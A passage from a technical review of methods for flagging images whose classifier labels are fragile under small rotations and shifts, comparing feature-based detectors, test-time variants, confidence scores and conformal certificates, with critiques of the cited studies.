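All images count equally when m = 0, but when m = 1, an image the model always classifies correctly counts about a hundredth as much as one it always gets wrong. For ResNet on CIFAR-10 at the 0.50 cutoff, raising m from 0 to 2 increased recall from 52% to 70% and lowered precision from 66% to 54%, with little change in F1. On SVHN the same setting lowered precision to 33%, so a company would have to tune m for its own data.

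Using more than 25 variants per image barely raised F1 on CIFAR-10, which was 0.49 with 6 variants, 0.57 with 25, and 0.58 with either 50 or 200. Fifty variants are too few to determine reliably whether an image near the cutoff is fragile, but random mistakes in marking images as fragile partly cancel out over tens of thousands of training images. Small differences in these results may be due to chance, since what appears to be the same SVHN experiment has an F1 of 0.577 in one table and 0.618 in another.

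### Running DeepRobust-B

DeepRobust-B needs no training. It makes 15 randomly rotated and shifted variants of the new image, runs the classifier on each and calculates the Simpson index of the labels. The tool treats the image as robust if the index is above a threshold and flags it otherwise. Zhong and colleagues chose 15 variants because the index's correlation with neighbour accuracy had passed 0.8 at that number and was rising only slowly.

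The threshold was set using images whose neighbour accuracy was already known, so the tool needs true labels once, for setup, but not for each new photograph.

### Scores and baselines

These are the average F1 scores over the nine networks, in percent:

| Method | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepRobust-B | 96.5 | 72.9 |
| DeepRobust-W | 76.9 | 61.1 |
| Flag every image | 62 | 32 |
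| Flag as many images as DeepRobust-W, at random | 47 | 18 |
| Flag images with low confidence | 26 | 15 |

Zhong and colleagues compared their tools with the last two methods. Flagging every image as fragile isn't useful, but it is a harder baseline to beat, and its score at each cutoff can be calculated from the share of fragile images. DeepRobust-W beats this baseline by only 15 points at the 0.75 cutoff but by 29 at 0.50, which is better evidence that the features contain information about fragility.

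Scores are highest on Fashion-MNIST, where high scores are also easiest to get. DeepRobust-W reached 91.4% for ResNet, but about 63% of the images were fragile, so flagging every image as fragile would have scored 77%.

The confidence baseline, which flags an image when confidence is below a fixed cutoff, performed poorly, apparently because the cutoff was too low. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, where about half the images were fragile at 0.75, it flagged only 14% of them, and 86% of those it flagged were fragile. For VGG on Fashion-MNIST, 99% of the images it flagged were fragile, but it found only about 5% of the fragile images. A higher cutoff would have found more of them, with some loss of precision.

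Zhong and colleagues attribute the low recall to fragile images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. Such images exist, and any confidence cutoff that caught them would also flag many robust ones. But a single cutoff can't show how common they are. A fair comparison would set the confidence cutoff to flag as many images as DeepRobust-W does, or compare how well the two methods rank images by fragility.

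### Does DeepRobust-B predict anything?

DeepRobust-B applies random rotations and shifts from the same ranges that define neighbour accuracy in this study, and checks how well the model's answers agree. This is a smaller version of the same measurement without the true label, so its success is weak evidence that fragility can be predicted. The tool can still be useful, since a company that can run the model 15 extra times per photograph may not care whether it predicts fragility or measures it. DeepRobust-W uses only the original image, so we shouldn't compare the two tools as if they performed the same task.

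It also limits the tool to variations that software can imitate. If the danger is that the object will be photographed from another side, DeepRobust-B can't make the variants it needs. DeepRobust-W could still work, provided someone had photographed a training set from several sides.

Some scores look too good for a sample of 15. For VGG on Fashion-MNIST, about 43% of the images had a neighbour accuracy between 0.50 and 0.75. If they were spread evenly over that range, about one in six would get at least 12 out of 15 right by luck and look robust. Some robust images would look fragile for the same reason. If the robust images were also spread evenly, F1 would be about 0.91, but the published figure is 0.991, with only about 130 mistakes in 10,000 images.

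The most likely explanation is that Zhong and colleagues calculated the index and the neighbour accuracy from the same variants, although they don't say whether they did. If so, the two numbers are almost bound to agree, and the 96.5% average is mainly a result of how they were calculated. The tool would still work with fresh variants, but probably less well than reported. Their AUROCs, above 0.97 at the 0.75 cutoff and above 0.87 at 0.50, may have the same problem.

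### Errors that never change

The index ignores the true label, so an image that receives the same wrong label in every variant has an index of 1, the same as a perfectly robust image. DeepRobust-B can't detect these consistently misclassified images, however many variants it uses.

The paper doesn't discuss stable-but-wrong images, which are a problem for its rule for setting the threshold. The rule sets the threshold to the highest index among the fragile images used to set up the tool. One stable-but-wrong image would raise the threshold to 1, and the tool would flag everything. Even an image with 90% of its copies under one wrong label would push the threshold to 0.82, and the tool would flag nearly every robust image with a neighbour accuracy below 0.90. That clearly didn't happen, because 95% of the CIFAR-10 images that DeepRobust-B flagged for ResNet at the 0.75 cutoff were fragile.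 Zhong and colleagues must have left some images out when they set the threshold, or used a different rule from the one they describe.

Consistently misclassified images seem to have been kept in the test itself. We can calculate from the published F1 scores and counts that, for DeepRobust-B on CIFAR-10, about 42% of the test images are fragile at one cutoff and 20% at the other, the same as in the full test set. The consistently misclassified images are therefore probably among those the tool missed.

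They would also help to explain why the average F1 drops from 96.5% to 72.9% at the lower cutoff. On CIFAR-10, recall falls from about 93% to 60%. An image with a neighbour accuracy below 0.50 gets mostly wrong answers, and if most of those are the same, its index is high. Precision also falls, because a robust image can have a low index. In the table of invented birds, the image with 60% correct answers counts as robust at this cutoff, but its index is lower than that of an image split evenly between bird and airplane.

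The index is a reasonable tool for finding answers that would change with a slightly different view, and consistently wrong images don't matter for that purpose. But they are the worst ones to miss if the company wants to know which answers to trust. Zhong and colleagues suggest that users can place more trust in predictions for images that their tools mark as robust, but for DeepRobust-B this advice is safe only if consistently wrong images are rare.

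### Steering in rain and fog

Zhong and colleagues also tried DeepRobust-W on three networks that steer a simulated car, using variants with artificial rain and fog. These networks output an angle and not a class, so they have no confidence score to compare with. The F1 scores at the 0.75 cutoff were as follows, and the second and fourth columns are again calculated from the published counts:

| Network | Fragile scenes | DeepRobust-W | Flag every scene | Random |
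| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chauffeur | 17% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| DAVE-2 | 23% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Epoch | 59% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Average | 33% | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

At the 0.50 cutoff, the average score was 0.48. The best score, 0.79 for Epoch, is hardly better than the score from flagging every scene. But 80% of the scenes that DeepRobust-W flagged were fragile, compared with 59% of all scenes, so the features helped somewhat.

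The scores are hard to compare between networks. A steering angle counted as correct if its error was below three times the network's own mean squared error on unaltered scenes, so less accurate networks had a wider tolerance. The test is useful mainly because it suggests that features can reveal sensitivity to a change other than rotation. It doesn't add evidence about spatial variation, and the rain was computer-generated.

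They did not try DeepRobust-B here, for two reasons. The first was that a self-driving car has no time to test variants, although testing 15 variants on CIFAR-10 took less than half a millisecond. The second was that two predicted angles are almost never exactly equal, so the Simpson index would be about the same for every scene. Measuring how far apart the angles are could solve this second problem.

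### A detector for a network it has never seen

DeepRobust-W works only for the network it was trained on. The 40th feature of one network does not correspond to the 40th feature of another, so every model update requires retraining the detector. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tried to build a detector that also works on new classifiers. They studied pixel noise chosen by an attacker, not rotation.

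An image counted as "attackable" if the smallest pixel change that altered the network's label was below 0.05, and "robust" if it was above 0.39. Images in between were in neither group. Three networks (VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet) were available for training, and a fourth, a wide ResNet, was kept for the test.

For each of the three known networks, Raina and Gales trained a small detector to predict from that network's features whether an image was attackable. They trained the detectors on images that the classifiers had not trained on, which avoids the weakness in DeepRobust-W. To judge a new image, they ran it through all three networks and averaged the detectors' predictions, without using the fourth network.

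They compared the detector with the confidence of the fourth network itself, and with the average confidence of the three known ones. The table gives F1 scores:

| Images to find | Dataset | Confidence, fourth network | Confidence, known networks | Detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackable on the fourth network | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
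| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

(CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.)

Raina and Gales conclude that confidence is an inadequate proxy for an image's distance from the class boundary, and the last two rows support this. But for attackable images, the ones a company would worry about, the detector was at most four points better than either kind of confidence, and on the fourth network alone it was slightly worse on CIFAR-10. This was a fairer test of confidence than the study by Zhong and colleagues, because every method used the threshold that gave it the best F1.

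Choosing the best threshold guarantees that every method scores at least as well as flagging every image, so a high F1 may just mean that attackable images are common.

The detector could not find images that were attackable on the fourth network but not on all of the known networks. When Raina and Gales measured attackability with a stronger attack, all three methods had the same F1 of 0.167 for these images on CIFAR-100, probably because no threshold did better than flagging every image.

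This limit probably applies to rotation too. The detector finds images that are difficult for all networks, but many failures depend on the network's design, as Zhang and colleagues found with their jammed photographs. A detector built using other networks would miss the failures specific to a new one, which would matter most to a company that has just updated its model.

The trained detectors should not be used for rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network against pixel noise did little or nothing to protect it against rotation, so an image that is robust to noise may not be robust to rotation. The detectors' design is easier to reuse. One could label images by their neighbour accuracy on three networks and test the detector on a fourth. After an update, the old network and its detector could serve as a stopgap until a new detector is ready.

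### Larger photographs

The evidence for these detectors comes from pictures 28 or 32 pixels wide and classifier designs from 2014 to 2017, except for the steering test, which used simulated road scenes of 320 by 120 pixels. Current networks on full-size photographs change their labels much less often under small shifts. With fewer fragile images, F1 would fall even if the detectors ranked images just as well.

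One recent method does work on larger photographs. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, predict whether a particular rotation and shift will flip the label, without running the network on the altered picture. They estimate how much the change will raise or lower the original margin.

First they work out how each pixel changes. Take three neighbouring pixels in a row, with values L, C and R. If the picture moves by a fraction of a pixel, the software blends the middle one with a neighbour, and its value changes by

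t(R − L)/2 + |t|(L − 2C + R)/2

where t is the distance, positive in one direction and negative in the other. For a white dot on a black background (L = 0, C = 1, R = 0), the first term is zero and the second is −|t|. Moving the dot by 0.2 pixels in either direction therefore dims the middle pixel from 1 to 0.8. A simpler method that assumes the change is proportional to t would predict no change at all.

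Rotation and shift also interact. If the rotation moves the dot 0.2 pixels to the right and the shift moves it 0.2 pixels to the left, the dot stays where it was and keeps its brightness. Calculating the two effects separately and adding them would instead give a dimming of 0.4.

The next step uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the margin:

predicted margin = original margin + sum over all pixels of (gradient × change in the pixel)

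Bounja and Sakat repeat this for a shortlist of rival classes and predict a flip if any margin falls below zero. Kalita and Singh showed that a flip depends on how far the logits move, which their margin test does not measure. Bounja and Sakat's method estimates it.

The method was tested on 256 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes as ImageNet, using a small ConvNeXt network and 64 combinations of rotation and shift for each photograph. It was wrong about 10.2% of the time, compared with 12.0% for adding the separate effects of rotation and shift. A third method, which estimates the effects by trying tiny changes, was wrong 10.0% of the time but took more computation to set up. In a separate search on CIFAR-10, the transformations chosen by the new method changed 51 labels, while those chosen using the separate effects changed 41.

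An error rate of 10% is good if half of the labels flip, but if only a tenth do, always predicting "no flip" is just as accurate. For ordinary photographs, that constant prediction would be wrong far less than 10% of the time, because the shifts were at most 0.4 pixels and the rotations about 0.15°. In the tests by Shifman and Weiss, even a random shift of a whole pixel changed the label of a larger ConvNeXt only 2% of the time. Bounja and Sakat selected groups of photographs with small margins, where flips are more common, so the method might still be useful for borderline images.

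Bounja and Sakat's gradient method is unlikely to work for large rotations, because the gradient describes the network's behaviour very close to the original picture. Engstrom and colleagues found images that a network mislabelled at one angle but labelled correctly at angles on either side, and a straight-line projection from 0° can't predict that pattern. Bounja and Sakat present the method as local and don't claim that it certifies a network's behaviour over a wider range.

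No one seems to have tested a detector like DeepRobust-W on full-size photographs and a current network, although it wouldn't take very much computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so 50 variants of each would take 64 million runs of the classifier. Training a ResNet-50 usually involves about 90 passes through the collection, or 115 million runs, and each takes more computation because the network's settings also have to be adjusted. A company that trains its own classifier could therefore add a detector with less computation than it used for training, but it would have to repeat the process each time it updated the classifier.

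## Do variants reveal more than the model's own confidence?

A classifier computes its confidence along with every answer, so using it takes no extra computation. Testing variants means running the model again for each one, which is worthwhile only if they reveal something that confidence doesn't. For finding wrong answers on ordinary images, counting how many altered copies get a different label works less well than using confidence alone. Averaging the model's probabilities over the copies works better than counting, and in some tests it works better than confidence. It is less clear how well confidence identifies fragile images, because the model classifies many of them correctly.

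### Six mild alterations

The largest comparison comes from Kalita and Singh, who made six altered copies of each image. One was rotated by 2°, and the others had slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, a slight blur or JPEG compression. They then calculated two numbers. Label stability is the share of the six copies that keep the original label, and confidence deviation is the average change in confidence. Together these give

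consistency score = (label stability + 1 − confidence deviation) / 2

If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.07 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.88.

The aim was to detect wrong answers on the *original* image, so AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the model labels the original image correctly, that counts as a right answer even if it gives every altered copy a different label.

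The images came from CIFAR-10, two collections of somewhat larger photographs (STL-10 and Intel-Scene) and the retinal scans described earlier. Most of the models were "frozen" networks, already trained on ImageNet and given only a new last layer for the task. Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which they call natively trained, and some small ensembles. They ran each setup three times, for a total of 201 evaluations.

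Only one of the six alterations, the rotation, is spatial. On the three collections of ordinary photographs, it caused between a fifth and a third of the label changes in frozen convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, it changed 9.8% of labels, while JPEG compression changed 21.7%. A test that used only rotations and shifts might give a different result.

### Confidence did better

These are the average AUROCs for each group of models:

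| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Natively trained CIFAR-10 networks | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen networks of varied design | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
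| Ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 below confidence, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The gap was smallest for the natively trained networks, but the consistency score beat confidence in only 3 of their 42 evaluations.

Kalita and Singh tested whether altered copies expose confident mistakes, which a confidence cutoff misses. They used predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 images per run, of which around 15 were wrong. Label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, no better than guessing. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. These figures are rough because each run had so few errors, but they give no reason to think that confident mistakes are especially unstable.

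Changing how the consistency score measures the change in confidence didn't help much. The best of several formulas raised its AUROC from 0.819 to 0.833. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and margin changed that model's AUROC by only 0.001. On the natively trained networks, stronger alterations lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 at the mildest of five settings to 0.755 at the strongest, probably because strong alterations also change many right answers.

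*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found no score that consistently detected more errors than plain softmax confidence. It compared nine scores on images from six kinds of medical scan or photograph.

### What a flip requires

Kalita and Singh explain their result with an inequality that relates flips to the margin. Suppose the original label is "bird" and the model assigns an altered copy to a rival class. Let m be the original margin, a the distance the bird logit moves, and b the distance the rival's logit moves.

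1. The bird logit starts at least m above the rival's, because m is its lead over the closest rival.
2. The rival gains the most ground when the bird logit falls by a and its own rises by b. It can overtake only if this is enough to close the gap, so m ≤ a + b.
3. The square (a − b)² is never negative, so 2ab ≤ a² + b². Adding a² + b² to both sides gives (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), and therefore a + b ≤ √2 × √(a² + b²).
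4. Let M be the total movement of the logits, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all of them. That sum includes a² and b², so √(a² + b²) ≤ M.

Putting these together, a flip requires

m ≤ √2 × M

In the first section's example, a rotation changed the logits for bird, airplane and cat by −0.8, +0.6 and +0.1. The total movement is √(0.64 + 0.36 + 0.01) ≈ 1.0, which could change the label only if the margin was about 1.4 or less. The margin was 1.0, and the label changed.

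The inequality doesn't work in reverse. If all three logits rise by 1, the total movement is 1.7 and the limit is 2.4, but the gaps between the logits stay the same and so does the label.

### When the copies add information

Whether the model's prediction changes on an altered copy of an image depends on the original logits and on how the alteration changes them. One run of the model already gives the original logits. Altered copies can therefore add information about errors only if alterations tend to change the logits differently for correctly and incorrectly classified images that have the same original logits.

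Suppose a model gives 100 images identical logits and classifies 70 of them correctly. If rotating the images changes 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones change. Wrong answers make up 30% of these changes, the same as their share of all 100 images, so a change doesn't help identify errors. If rotation instead changes 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 7 right answers and 12 wrong ones change. Wrong answers then make up 63% of the changes, so the test does help identify errors.

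To see which case is more realistic, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of the 84 evaluations of the first two groups into ten bands by margin. Within each band, they checked whether the logits moved farther for wrong answers than for right ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, and only 37 of the 84 were above 0.5. Among images with similar margins, the amount of movement was almost useless for finding errors.

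That is good evidence for their explanation, but the test measured only how far the logits moved. The logits of correctly classified and misclassified images might move equally far but in different directions, with those of misclassified images moving towards the true class more often. Label stability partly reflects direction, and its AUROC within the bands was slightly higher, at 0.535. Other ways of using the copies do seem to provide more information.

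### Averaging works better than counting

A score based on variants clearly beat confidence on unaltered images in only one case, the natively trained networks. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over mirror images and copies shifted by two pixels, and used the confidence of that average as the score. Its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. They had predicted that no score of this kind would beat confidence.

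On the 13 networks of varied design, averaging the probabilities only matched the model's own confidence, at 0.865. Counting how often the variants' labels agreed scored 0.742, so it matters how the variants are used. Counting discards most of what the model computes. Suppose a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.90 on the original and 0.55 and 0.60 on two variants. No label changes, so the count shows full agreement, but the average probability drops to 0.68.

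Yuval Bahat and Gregory Shakhnarovich reached a similar conclusion over several years. In their first study, *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018), they trained a small network to detect errors from the classifier's highest logits. One version used only the original image. The other also used the logits from five altered copies (mirrored, blurred, converted to grey, or with changed contrast or brightness). Its AUROC was higher on all three datasets:

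| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Detector with the original only | Detector with altered copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL-10 | 72% | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 81% | 0.866 | 0.875 |

This is close to a direct test of whether copies add anything to the original logits, and they did help slightly. The result doesn't contradict the near-zero result for logit movement, because this detector could use the direction each logit moved. However, the gain was smallest for the most accurate classifier, and none of the five alterations was a rotation or shift.

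A simpler score did less well. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) measured how much mirroring an image changed the classifier's probabilities. On ImageNet, a score of this type had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.842 for confidence. On CIFAR-100 the two were practically equal, and on classifiers trained differently the new score did worse than confidence.

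*Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020) replaced the earlier comparison with an average of the predicted class's probability over 12 to 40 variants, mostly shifts and mirror images. This average ranked errors better than the model's own confidence on every dataset tested, but the practical benefit varied widely. With an accepted error rate of 1%, averaging let the model answer 56% of the house-number pictures in SVHN instead of 17%. On ImageNet photographs, the gain was only 1.7 percentage points. Confidence was an unusually poor guide on SVHN, which left more room for improvement.

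The researchers chose the variations separately for each dataset, using images they had set aside, so a company would have to do the same. The choice matters especially for rotation. When they replaced the model's confidence on the original image with its confidence on a single copy rotated by 3°, the ranking of errors got worse on all three datasets they tested. A five-pixel shift did little harm on two of them.

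*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can worsen the classification of small medical images, because the average can differ systematically from the prediction on the original.

### When confidence is misleading

The consistency score should stop being redundant with the model's confidence when something has distorted the original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of CIFAR-10 pictures with 19 kinds of artificial damage. Across all 19, the consistency score was still slightly worse than confidence (0.828 against 0.835), but under four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

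Noise raised the networks' average confidence to 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring was the most useful alteration on these images. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that depended on the noise is likely to change. Two noisy images can have the same logits, one because of the object and the other because of the noise, and the blurred copies help to tell them apart. The consistency score was also much better than confidence at detecting images that an attacker had altered, although an attacker who knew about the check could evade it.

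An operator would normally want to combine the consistency score with confidence, since it isn't always clear which is more reliable. Kalita and Singh trained statistical models to do this and measured how much the consistency information improved the AUROC on noisy images:

| Labelled images used to train the combination | Gain on noisy images |
| --- | --- |
| Images with the same kind of noise | 0.13 |
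| All other kinds of damage, including other noise | 0.067 |
| Undamaged images only | 0.009 |
| All other kinds of damage, but no noise | 0.002 |

On blurred images, a combination trained without any blur did 0.046 worse than confidence and margin alone. A company would therefore need labelled examples of roughly the damage it expects. If it knows its camera produces noisy pictures, it could use the blur check without training anything, but that check wouldn't protect against a problem it hasn't foreseen. The 19 kinds of damage cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so they don't show whether a tilted camera makes confidence misleading in the same way.

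### Errors caused by the mix of classes

Some errors are confident and stable for a reason that has little to do with the individual image. In the retinal scans, for example, drusen were much rarer in the training data than in the test data. A network trained on data where drusen are rare will tend to choose a more common class, and small alterations to the scan don't change that tendency.

Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding a fixed amount to each logit:

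ln(class's share of the new data / class's share of the training data)

For drusen, the adjustment is ln(0.25 / 0.08) = 1.14. For normal scans, which made up 47% of the training data, it is ln(0.25 / 0.472) = −0.64. The share of drusen cases recognised rose from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the retinal models tested. The adjustment takes almost no computation, but it requires knowing the mix of classes in the new data. Estimating the mix without labels gave a smaller improvement.

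They also created the problem deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a CIFAR-10 training set. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, yet its labels for pictures of these two classes stayed the same under 82% of alterations. It makes sense to check whether the model fails to recognise most of a rare class before testing variants to find errors of this kind.

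### A no-flip certificate

The consistency score was disappointing, but the flip inequality can use the margin alone to identify images that are very unlikely to flip. Kalita and Singh call this a conformal certificate, after conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a sample of past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

Suppose a company has 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the camera it will use, and wants a 5% level:

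1. For each photograph, it makes the six altered copies, finds the largest total movement of the logits and multiplies it by √2. A photograph can flip only if its margin is no larger than this number.
2. It sorts the 1,000 numbers from smallest to largest.
3. It calculates 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, rounds up to 951 and takes the 951st smallest number as the threshold.
4. It runs the model once on each new photograph and certifies the label if the margin is above the threshold.

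If the threshold is 6.0, for example, a photograph with a margin of 7.2 gets a certificate and one with a margin of 4.1 doesn't.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new photograph's number with those of the other 1,000. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/1,001, or just under 5%. If it is at or below the threshold, a certified margin is large enough that the classification cannot flip. The chance that a new photograph is certified and then flips is therefore at most 5%.

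The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations. At the 5% level, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, ranging from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The model was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest, but this accuracy is not guaranteed. The method certifies images whose margin is above a cutoff, and the model is more often right on images with large margins anyway.

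The 5% limit applies to the share of *all* images that are certified and then flip, not to the share of certified images that flip. With 23.2% of images certified, the guarantee would allow about a fifth of those to flip. With 1.2% certified, it would hold even if all of them did. In the actual results, only about one certified image in 1,000 changed its label, but the guarantee does not ensure a rate that low.

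The certificate also covers only the alterations used to set the threshold. In this case, that is a rotation of exactly 2° in one direction, whereas the formal methods described earlier try to cover every angle up to 2°. A company could instead set the threshold with random rotations of up to 30°, and the same argument would apply to new rotations drawn the same way. But larger rotations would probably change the logits more and raise the threshold, leaving few images with a large enough margin.

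Finally, the new images have to resemble those used to set the threshold. If the camera or the scene changes, the logits may move farther than before, and the guarantee no longer applies. When Kalita and Singh applied a threshold from undamaged CIFAR-10 images to damaged ones, no certified image flipped, but the method certified fewer than 1% of the damaged images. A company would have to set a new threshold after any such change, but it wouldn't need new labels.

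### Wrong images and fragile images

These results may seem to conflict with those of Zhong and colleagues, whose confidence baseline missed most fragile images while their own tools found many more. Three differences between the studies could together explain why the results differ.

The first is the target, since Kalita and Singh looked for wrong answers while Zhong and colleagues looked for images with low neighbour accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks in the older study got about 10% of the test images wrong, but 42% of the images were fragile at the 0.75 cutoff. A perfect error detector would flag only that 10%, so it would find at most a quarter of the fragile images. Good results at detecting errors therefore don't show that confidence can detect fragility.

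The second is the size of the variation. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a margin of 2 and one of a ship has a margin of 5. If a 2° rotation can reduce either margin by at most 3, only the dog's label can flip, and the margin ranks the two correctly. If a 30° rotation reduces the dog's margin by 1 and the ship's by 6, only the ship's label flips, and the ranking is wrong. Larger rotations are more likely to move the logits enough to overcome the margin, and confidence does not directly measure that movement.

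The third is how the studies used confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks all the images, whereas Zhong and colleagues used a single fixed cutoff that was probably too low. Most of the images below the cutoff were fragile, but that doesn't show how well confidence ranks the images above it.

There is some evidence that the margin ranks images by stability when the alterations are mild. Kalita and Singh report rank correlations between margin and label stability of 0.40 to 0.68, depending on the model and dataset. Because each image has only six copies, many images have the same label stability, which limits how high the correlation can be.

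Work on pixel noise provides better evidence. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the distance to failure for each of 10,000 test images, meaning the smallest pixel change that would flip its classification, and compared that ranking with the ranking by margin. It used networks trained to resist pixel noise, because ordinary networks are so easy to fool that almost every image counts as vulnerable. For most of the networks, the two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of up to 0.86, and the margin identified the vulnerable images very well. For the two exceptions, a small model trained to estimate the distance using the feature vector did better than the margin. Confidence or margin may be enough for some networks, while others need a detector that uses the features.

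Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, also studied what features can add, but for detecting errors. They found that measures of how clearly an image's features separate its class from the others barely improve detection when added to confidence. DeepRobust-W's distance to class centres is a measure of this type. Adding a measure of how unusual the features were for their class did help. This measure uses a part of the feature vector that has little effect on confidence, and it doesn't require running the model on any variants. Confidence combined with it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on changed data. A similar measure might help to find fragile images, but the study didn't test that.

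### The experiment that would decide

No one seems to have compared these methods directly on fragile images under rotation. The experiment would take several current networks and about 10,000 full-size photographs that none of them had trained on. For each network, it would measure every photograph's neighbour accuracy with several hundred random rotations and shifts, once for rotations of up to 2° and once for up to 30°. It would then compare how well each of these ranks the fragile images:

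- confidence and margin
- a detector trained on the feature vector, like DeepRobust-W
- the labels of 15 variants, drawn separately from those used to measure neighbour accuracy
- the average probability over the same 15 variants

The comparison should also test each method combined with confidence, since a method that predicts failures less well than confidence can still improve the prediction when the two are used together. It should report results separately for photographs that the network classifies correctly when upright. Otherwise a method could score well just by detecting photographs that the network already misclassifies upright, which confidence already does.

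With 740 variants per photograph, each range would take 7.4 million runs per network, or fewer than six passes through the ImageNet training set. If the margin did as well as the feature detector on the correctly classified photographs, a company could flag fragile images without extra computation. If the feature detector did clearly better, it would be worth training one for each new version of the model. If only the 15 variants worked at 30°, the company would have to run the model several times on each photograph.

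## What can be done with a fragile image while the model is running?

When a detector flags an image, a company can pass it to a person, take another picture, switch to a fallback, or correct the image and run the model again. The choice depends largely on how much time there is. A hospital can ask a radiologist to look at a scan, but there is no time for a person to review an image from a car approaching a junction, so the car's fallback might be to slow down.

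Taking another picture is easy if the camera still points at the object. For an image with a neighbour accuracy of 0.5, the new answer is no more likely to be right than the old one, but if the two differ, the company knows that at least one is wrong. A second model is of limited use as a fallback. In the ImageNet comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the robust model was right on only 18% of the photographs that the ordinary model got wrong.

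### Answering some images and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, the model answers only when an image's score passes a threshold. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines coverage as the share of images the model answers. Risk is the error rate among those answers, and a risk-coverage curve shows how risk falls as the model answers fewer images.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this curve for a ResNet-18 network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with confidence as the score:

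| Coverage | Errors among the answers | Risk | Images passed on | Errors among those passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 283 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 425 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 2,000 | 610 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 3,000 | 665 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 700 |

Reviewing a fairly small number of the least confident answers brings most of the benefit. The 1,000 least confident answers include 425 errors, the next 1,000 include 185, and the 1,000 after that include only 55.

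The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It was 0.009 here, compared with 0.071 for a random order and about 0.003 for a perfect order. Confidence also did better than variants on this measure in Kalita and Singh's tests. For their frozen convolutional networks, the area was 0.055 with confidence, 0.071 with the consistency score and 0.115 with label stability alone.

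A company also has to choose the threshold, and Gogulapati shows how to do this with a guarantee on the error rate. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted images in a labelled sample and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this limit below a target. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% target, the chosen threshold accepted 845 images, of which 15 (1.8%) were misclassified, and the upper limit was 4.0%. On the test set, it accepted 84.8% of images, and 2.1% of those were misclassified. With only 250 labelled images, the upper limits were looser and the share of images accepted dropped to 70.8%.

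Gogulapati also tried adding the distance between an image's features and the centre of its predicted class, a measure similar to the one behind DeepRobust-W. This made the ranking worse, and at 50% coverage 34 errors got through instead of 8. The experiment used one training run and unaltered images, and more sophisticated distances might do better, but a company shouldn't assume that an extra signal will help.

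### The cost of alarms

These figures concern wrong answers. For fragility, we can make a similar calculation from the results that Zhong and colleagues report for DeepRobust-W. For their ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 2,490 of the 10,000 test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.50. The three settings differ in how heavily the detector's training favoured fragile images:

| Setting | Images flagged | Fragile images found | False alarms | Fragile images missed | Fragile share of unflagged images |
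| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
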